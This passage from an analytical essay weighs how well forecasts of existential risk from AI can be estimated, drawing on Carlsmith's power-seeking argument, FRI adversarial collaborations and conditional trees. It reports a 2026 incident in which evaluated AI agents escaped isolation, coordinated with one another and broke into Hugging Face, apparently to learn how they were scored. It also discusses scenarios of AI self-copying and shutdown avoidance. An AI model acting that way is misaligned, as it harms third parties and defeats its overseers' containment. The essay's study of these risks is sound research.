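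*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the chance of an error in the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment may be as high as 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. That chance would dominate any upper limit on the risk, but an error in the assessment wouldn't itself cause a catastrophe. Estimating the risk also requires P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the assessment is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is.

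### Arguments with many steps

The best-known calculation for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith split the argument for danger into six steps and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over humans would do for those plans | 65% |
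| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

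Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. That figure covers a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with the experts' 6% for extinction from all causes. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first step, the product would have risen only to about 8%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about some of the other steps too.

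Writing out the steps makes an estimate much easier to criticise. A reader who thinks that companies will keep dangerous systems off the market can change one number and see how the final estimate changes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims for which researchers can look for evidence, such as whether some AI systems will know that they are in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence supports a version as strong as the argument from power-seeking requires. If he is right, the probability of the third or fourth step should probably fall, though AI could still be dangerous for other reasons.

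The product is extremely sensitive to small changes, however. Six steps at 70% each give

0.7^6 ≈ 12%,

and six at 50% give 1.6%. To end up at 5%, a forecaster needs an average of about 61% per step, and to end up at 1%, about 46%. Few people could say with any confidence whether a claim about the politics of the 2060s deserves 46% or 61%. When Carlsmith put in the lowest and highest values that he found reasonable, his total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he says that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood.

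Some mistakes in this kind of calculation push the answer down. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps will tend to lower the total. Carlsmith also worries that it is hard to imagine really learning that the earlier steps are true. For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be one in which AI is hard to control, where each of six steps has a 90% chance, or one in which it is easy, where each has a 50% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 70% chance, and a forecaster who multiplies these figures gets 12%. But the correct answer is

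0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.5^6 ≈ 27%.

Each step that comes true is evidence that AI is hard to control, so later steps should get higher probabilities, reaching 88% by the sixth. A forecaster who assigns 70% to every step gets an overall probability less than half the correct one.

Listing steps can also hide other routes to the same outcome. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second step, or a less sophisticated system might seek power. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two. He also leaves out disasters in which AI doesn't seek power itself, such as one in which it helps the wrong people gain power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the probability of an existential outcome that follows a specified catastrophe from the probability of any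 existential outcome, because people could also permanently lose control of their future through gradual changes in institutions. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a total risk of about 18%, so an analyst who studied only one would miss most of the risk.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of the opposite error, in which slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes can make the total far too high. Suppose there are 20 independent routes with a true probability of 0.2% each, and a forecaster rounds each one up to 1% to avoid decimals. The total comes out at 18% instead of 4%. Similarly, the public gives higher estimates when causes are named.

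One way to look for such errors is to divide the problem differently and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had adjusted his probabilities to make the versions consistent, and he says he was used to thinking in the original six steps, so the match is weak evidence. A better check would be to have several people each estimate only one version.

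### Whether the probabilities for AI mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is more fundamental than multiplication errors. They say there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for human extinction from AI.

An inductive estimate uses past cases, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of other animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can show whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. A deductive estimate uses a reliable model of how the world works, as estimates of asteroid impacts do. Researchers have tried to estimate when AI will match people by comparing computers with the human brain, but these estimates depend on much shakier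 assumptions and don't address loss of control.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses. They note that a quarter of the AI experts in the forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. They worry more about the forecasters' reasons than about this spread. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model. Some speculated that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might leave people alone because it could find resources in space. Anyone might have such ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to trust a forecaster's hunch more than another person's.

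They think a good track record wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody could use it to detect a habit of overestimating very small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

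The thought experiment makes the two forecasters seem harder to tell apart than they are. Only one of its events in a hundred has a probability below 1%, so the forecasters nearly always give the same answer. A researcher who tested them only on nearly impossible events could detect the second forecaster's habit with about 300 independent ones. The difficulty is finding 300 such events that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that we can't tell from any existing record who can judge this risk.

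They also argue, less convincingly, that it is rational for an uncertain forecaster to report the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic score severely penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Reporting the average, 2.55%, gives the best expected score. That is also the forecaster's honest probability, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated it.

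Their conclusion is about public policy, and they don't object to forecasting as research or for private decisions. They argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. A ban on releasing powerful AI models openly, for example, would burden some people, and a forecaster's unexplained 10% wouldn't justify that burden even if the number happened to be accurate.

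Defenders of rough numbers reply partly that some uses don't require accuracy. According to Rowe and Beard, predicting a disaster and weighing the costs of preventing it require an accurate probability, but deciding which hazard to work on first requires only a ranking. Coordinating different groups may require only an upper or lower limit that everyone accepts. They also argue that a very wide range is not a reason to ignore a hazard. If the yearly risk of nuclear war could be anywhere from 0.001% to 7%, the top of the range is a reason to pay more attention to it. But they warn that a careless number can do more harm than no number, especially if someone uses it for a purpose it wasn't meant for.

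Carlsmith argues that people who care about the future will act on some view of these risks whether or not they state a probability. A government that does nothing about AI because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if the danger is small enough to leave alone. He would rather write 5% than "significant risk" because others can then see how far they disagree with him. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, thinks that past cases can help with events that look unique. Before 2015, no country had left the eurozone, but forecasters could still learn from failed negotiations and withdrawals from other treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics but argue that extinction from AI is far less like anything that has happened before.

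Rough numbers seem good enough for some rankings. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is 4,000 times the chance that an asteroid over a kilometre wide hits the Earth this century. Even if his estimate were 100 times too high, the pandemic risk would still be 40 times as large. The comparison also overstates the asteroid risk, because most asteroids of that size wouldn't kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections mostly don't undermine this kind of comparison.

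They count much more strongly against any claim that the risk from AI is 5% rather than 0.5% or 30%. Ord says his numbers aim to give the right order of magnitude. Such an estimate would be within about a factor of three of the truth, which is almost exactly how close 5% would need to be to count as roughly right. But aiming for the right order of magnitude is no evidence of having found it. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, so many of them must have the wrong order of magnitude even if their median is correct.

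## Evidence that would separate warranted from mistaken concern

New evidence can help choose between a high and a low estimate of extinction risk only if it is more probable under one estimate than the other. Even a century of survival is weak evidence for the low estimate, and five years of survival is much weaker. The probability of surviving five years is 0.997 if the risk is 5% a century and almost exactly 1 if it is 0.05%.

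A precursor, meaning an observable event that is more likely to come first if a catastrophe is on its way, can do much better. Suppose some precursor has a 60% chance of appearing within five years if the higher estimate is right and a 15% chance if the lower one is. If someone starts at even odds and the precursor appears, the probability that the higher estimate is right becomes

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 80%,

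and if it doesn't appear, the probability becomes

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.85) = 32%.

The probability would rise to about 98% if three independent precursors of this kind all appeared, and fall to about 9% if none did. If all three had the same cause, such as faster progress in AI, together they would provide little more evidence than one.

People need to state the 60% and the 15% before they know what happened. Otherwise, a worried person can easily claim to have expected the event all along, and a relaxed person can claim that it was never a bad sign. Stating the figures in advance also exposes the common mistake of expecting the evidence to increase one's worry on balance. Someone at even odds should expect the precursor with a probability of 37.5%. Their estimate would rise to 80% if it occurs and fall to 32% if it doesn't, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, is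 50%. If they expect the evidence to raise their estimate on average, their estimate should already be higher.

### Opponents who looked for a decisive question

Finding such precursors is much harder than doing the arithmetic. The most thorough attempt is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI worked with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. In the tournament, all the sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism community recommended most of the concerned participants.

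The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, a definition that covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the sceptics. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI.

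Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, both groups described the other's case much as its supporters did. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, a forecast outsiders might expect them to dispute.

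The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed more about timing than about the long-run danger. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the dispute about risk this century is therefore about speed. A sceptic can think AI is very dangerous, give a tiny estimate for 2100, and so appear unworried on the usual survey question.

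### What would change their minds

Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Staff turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the long-run risk would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers for some of these questions.

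| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to the concerned | Chance, according to the sceptics | Concerned group's estimate of AI catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics' estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI kills people in two separate events, the later one deadlier | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
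| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution for making AI safe | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Four peer-reviewed studies show AI systems pursuing goals such as self-preservation | 65% | 14% | 21% | 0.15% |

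A theoretical solution would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than 90% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments in either direction, but they would raise their estimate about tenfold if evaluators demonstrated dangerous abilities. That finding would hardly affect the concerned group, who already expect AI to develop such abilities. Several more years of progress without those abilities would mildly reassure them.

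The last row of the table is nearly identical to the imaginary precursor with probabilities of 60% and 15%. If the four studies appear, the concerned group's forecast will have been better by a factor of more than four. Yet for the median participant in both groups, this question had no value as evidence about catastrophe. A forecast can show who understands AI research best without providing much evidence about whether AI will destroy humanity. Treating the two groups' forecasts as the 60% and the 15% requires assuming that whoever is right about the next few years is also right about 2100, and the tournament's first results give little support for that.

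Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative each question was by its value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty that a person expects the answer to remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is its entropy,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

In one of their examples, Alice gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance, so her entropy is about 0.500. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show certain dangerous behaviour by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Her average entropy afterwards will be

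0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) ≈ 0.490,

so the answer will remove only about 2% of her uncertainty. By the project's standards, that is a good question. The most informative question for the median concerned participant, about the five safety researchers, would remove 2.4%, and the most informative one for the median sceptic, about other superforecasters, would remove 1.15%.

Each group's best question was therefore whether people like themselves would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way can be reasonable, because if a trusted colleague becomes much more worried, something important has probably happened. But it could also stop a whole group from changing its view, because every member is waiting for the others to change first.

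### Why one question removes so little disagreement

The question about self-copying and avoiding shutdown did the most to bring the two groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is arithmetical. A sceptic's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to it ever rising to 1%, because a higher chance would put their present estimate above 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), makes the similar point that if a single question could be expected to resolve most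 of a dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

The distance between 2030 and 2100 matters too. Treat the sceptics' medians as one person's views, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a 1% chance of the evaluators' finding and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they find it. The chance of the finding in a world where AI does cause a catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.01 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 10%.

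This sceptic thinks that even if disaster is coming, such a sign would probably not appear by 2030. Its absence would therefore be weak evidence of safety, as would the absence of any other precursor that could easily arrive in 2050 instead.

The answers are also noisy. Participants considered the evaluators' finding twice, in slightly different words, once for ten minutes and once for about an hour. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of the finding was 40% on the quick version and 25% on the slow one. The sceptics said the finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 0.25% on the quick version and to 1% on the slow one. With 11 people in each group, one or two answers can change a question's place in the ranking.

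Rosenberg and colleagues also did not ask what people would think if several of the events happened together. Four alarming events would be much harder to dismiss as flukes than one.

### Building a tree of warning signs

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked about combinations of events. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches according to whether each event happens and gives the probability of the final outcome at the end of every branch. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and asked them to name events on the way to human extinction from AI that would greatly change their estimates of its probability. They turned the answers into 75 questions and chose a smaller set for eight superforecasters and 11 experts to forecast in detail.

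The superforecasters found these questions more informative than the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, they were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The websites' users mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while the experts in the interviews more often named actual harm and failures to make AI safe.

The most informative question for 2030, for both experts and superforecasters, was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of things such as bank accounts, elections or the internet. If this happened, the experts' estimates of the probability of extinction would nearly double, and the superforecasters' average estimate would rise 13-fold. Nearly all of the superforecasters' increase came from one person, who would go from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven would not change their estimates on average.

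Some events would push experts and superforecasters in opposite directions. If nobody has built a safe AI system with general human-level abilities by 2070, the experts would raise their estimate of extinction risk by about half, and the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that no system with those abilities existed, safe or unsafe, whereas the experts presumably pictured unsafe ones. If so, the two groups were imagining different events, and the question can't test their views against each other.

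The superforecasters then considered four events in all sixteen combinations:

- AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030.
- Experts conclude by 2030 that a pathogen able to cause extinction will soon be feasible at low cost.
- AI kills more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and the world responds badly.
- Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it seeks power.

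The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four disasters happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. Together, the four questions are far more informative than a typical single question, but even after all four disasters, the superforecasters' estimate would be below the experts' current average of 17%.

These figures come from seven people, two of whom had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the main survey several months earlier. The researchers present the ratings as a demonstration of the method. The public can now try it through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting website that includes the main question and four of the indicators. Neither study asked a sample of ordinary people what would change their minds, so nobody knows which precursors would raise or lower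 the public's 5% estimate.

### What had happened by late 2026

One forecast about biological risk has had an early test. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists estimated that the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic would rise several-fold once AI could match expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of them expected AI to take until at least 2030 to reach that level, but one model had done so before the study came out.

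The result is evidence about one step in the argument for concern, that AI will give more people access to expert knowledge. It doesn't show whether a beginner can turn good advice into a working pathogen, whether anyone with that ability wants to kill billions of people, or whether any pathogen could kill everyone. It also doesn't confirm the specialists' higher figure for epidemics, which was a conditional forecast, because only the condition has been met so far. The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would advance, as they did on the tournament's questions about AI progress. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.05% because they doubt the later steps has little reason to change that figure.

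The July 2026 event is closer to the questions in the adversarial collaboration. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the evaluation group that the crux question had named under its old name, ARC Evals, reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and taken part in the break-in. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

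The sceptics had said that a real-world demonstration of this sort would persuade them more than theory. The agents went far outside their task in pursuit of an ordinary goal, and the measures meant to isolate them failed. But the incident falls short of the finding in the crux question, which requires AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world. OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the attack and moved to contain them. The agents were also taking a test of hacking, so their choice of target is more informative than the hacking itself.

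It is less clear whether the event meets the description in the conditional tree. McCaslin and colleagues list hacking as one kind of power-seeking, but the description also requires that developers try to disable or destroy the system because of it, and people could argue about whether containing a group of agents counts. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this problem. Someone who fears AI may imagine a frightening event when they read such a question, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless one that only technically fits the wording.

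Evidence about one of Carlsmith's six steps can't settle a disagreement about another. The break-in bears mainly on his third step, that it is much harder to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than AI that will. Raising that step's probability from 40% to 70% and leaving the rest alone raises Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 9%. A sceptic might accept his other figures but give only a 1% chance, instead of 40%, that the problem would grow until nearly all of humanity lost power. The same change to the third step raises the sceptic's total from 0.13% to 0.22%. Both estimates grow by three quarters, so Carlsmith's is still 40 times the sceptic's.

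Losing control of AI would also not necessarily lead to extinction. In a comment on the institute's summary, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he otherwise largely agreed with the concerned group, but thought human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with his views could see a break-in as strong evidence of danger and still change their estimate of extinction by less than a percentage point.

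### What 2030 will add

Many of the tournament's questions are due to be resolved at the end of 2030. They include whether AI, nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens will have caused a global catastrophe or human extinction by then, and whether a nuclear attack will have killed more than 1,000 people. Others concern how much computing power and money developers will have put into the largest AI training run, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists.

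The questions about extinction will be the least useful. If humanity survives, the result will favour the superforecasters' median for AI, 0.0001%, over the AI experts' 0.02% by a factor of only 1.0002. A nuclear attack would be much more informative about the risk of nuclear war, but it wouldn't show whether such a war could kill everyone. The questions about computing power and Bostrom's opinion are about how fast AI is advancing, but both sides of the adversarial collaboration already expected very powerful AI this century.

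Most of the collaboration's own questions also resolve in 2030. They could show which group has the better picture of near-term AI, but the institute's summary leaves open how much that should affect trust in the group's estimate for 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest another use for the questions, which doesn't require knowing the true risk. As the questions resolve, researchers could go back to the forecasters and check whether they change their estimates as much as they said they would. If sceptics said a certain finding would move them from 0.1% to 1% but then stay at 0.1%, or if worried experts find a reason to ignore every reassuring result, they are not responding to evidence in the way they claimed.

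### Testing the people who make the estimates

In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the experts and the accurate forecasters "might both be wrong". Three kinds of experiment could help researchers find out without waiting until 2030, and each would take months.

The cheapest test would give experts and superforecasters the same randomised mix of answer formats and examples already proposed for the public. If the experts' median stayed near 6% in every version, that figure would at least reflect what they believe. If it fell below 1%, much of their agreement with the public would come from how the question was asked. The examples should include fairly likely disasters as well as rare ones such as lightning strikes, so that they don't only push answers down.

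A stable answer can still be wrong, so researchers would also need to check participants' small percentages against hundreds of rare events whose outcomes they are unlikely to remember, such as whether a particular dam failed in a given decade or a particular volcano erupted. Suppose a group gives 5% to each of 300 unrelated events. If the group is calibrated, about 15 of them should have happened, and the chance that three or fewer did is only about 1 in 6,000. Three would suggest that the group says 5% when the probability is closer to 1%, while 45 would suggest that the probability is about 15%. Researchers could then correct the group's estimate of human extinction by the same factor, although they would have to assume that people misuse small percentages in the same way for extinction as for dams.

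The last experiment would test whether people borrow one another's figures. Researchers could recruit scientists from neighbouring fields, pay them to study the hazards for several weeks, and give them the main arguments on both sides without anyone's probabilities. The scientists would record their estimates privately before any discussion. A randomly chosen subset would first see earlier estimates, with some shown figures around 0.1% and others figures around 30%. If the answers followed the figures people saw, a cluster at 5% would mainly reflect which figures had been in circulation. If people who saw no figures still arrived near 5%, and for different reasons, their agreement would support that estimate.

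Each of these results would, on its own, be weak evidence for one of the three hypotheses about the estimate that experts and the public share.

| Evidence | Favours "both roughly right" | Favours "both too high" | Favours "both too low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised answer formats, checked against known risks | The most accurate format gives medians between 1.7% and 15% | The most accurate format gives medians below 1.7% | The most accurate format gives medians above 15% |
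| Hundreds of rare events given 5% | About 5% of them happen | Fewer than about 1.7% happen | More than about 15% happen |
| Estimates made before seeing other people's | Most fall near 5%, for varied reasons | Most fall well below 1.7% | Most fall above 15% |
| Precursors | They appear about as often as people near 5% predicted | They stay rare although AI and biotechnology become far more capable | Several unrelated ones appear early and safeguards keep failing |

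The two groups could also get different results. If rare events happened about as often as the experts said but only a fifth as often as the public said, the experts' median would stay at 6% and the public's would fall from 5% to 1%. The medians would no longer agree, and the hypothesis that both groups are right would fail, even though one group might still be right.
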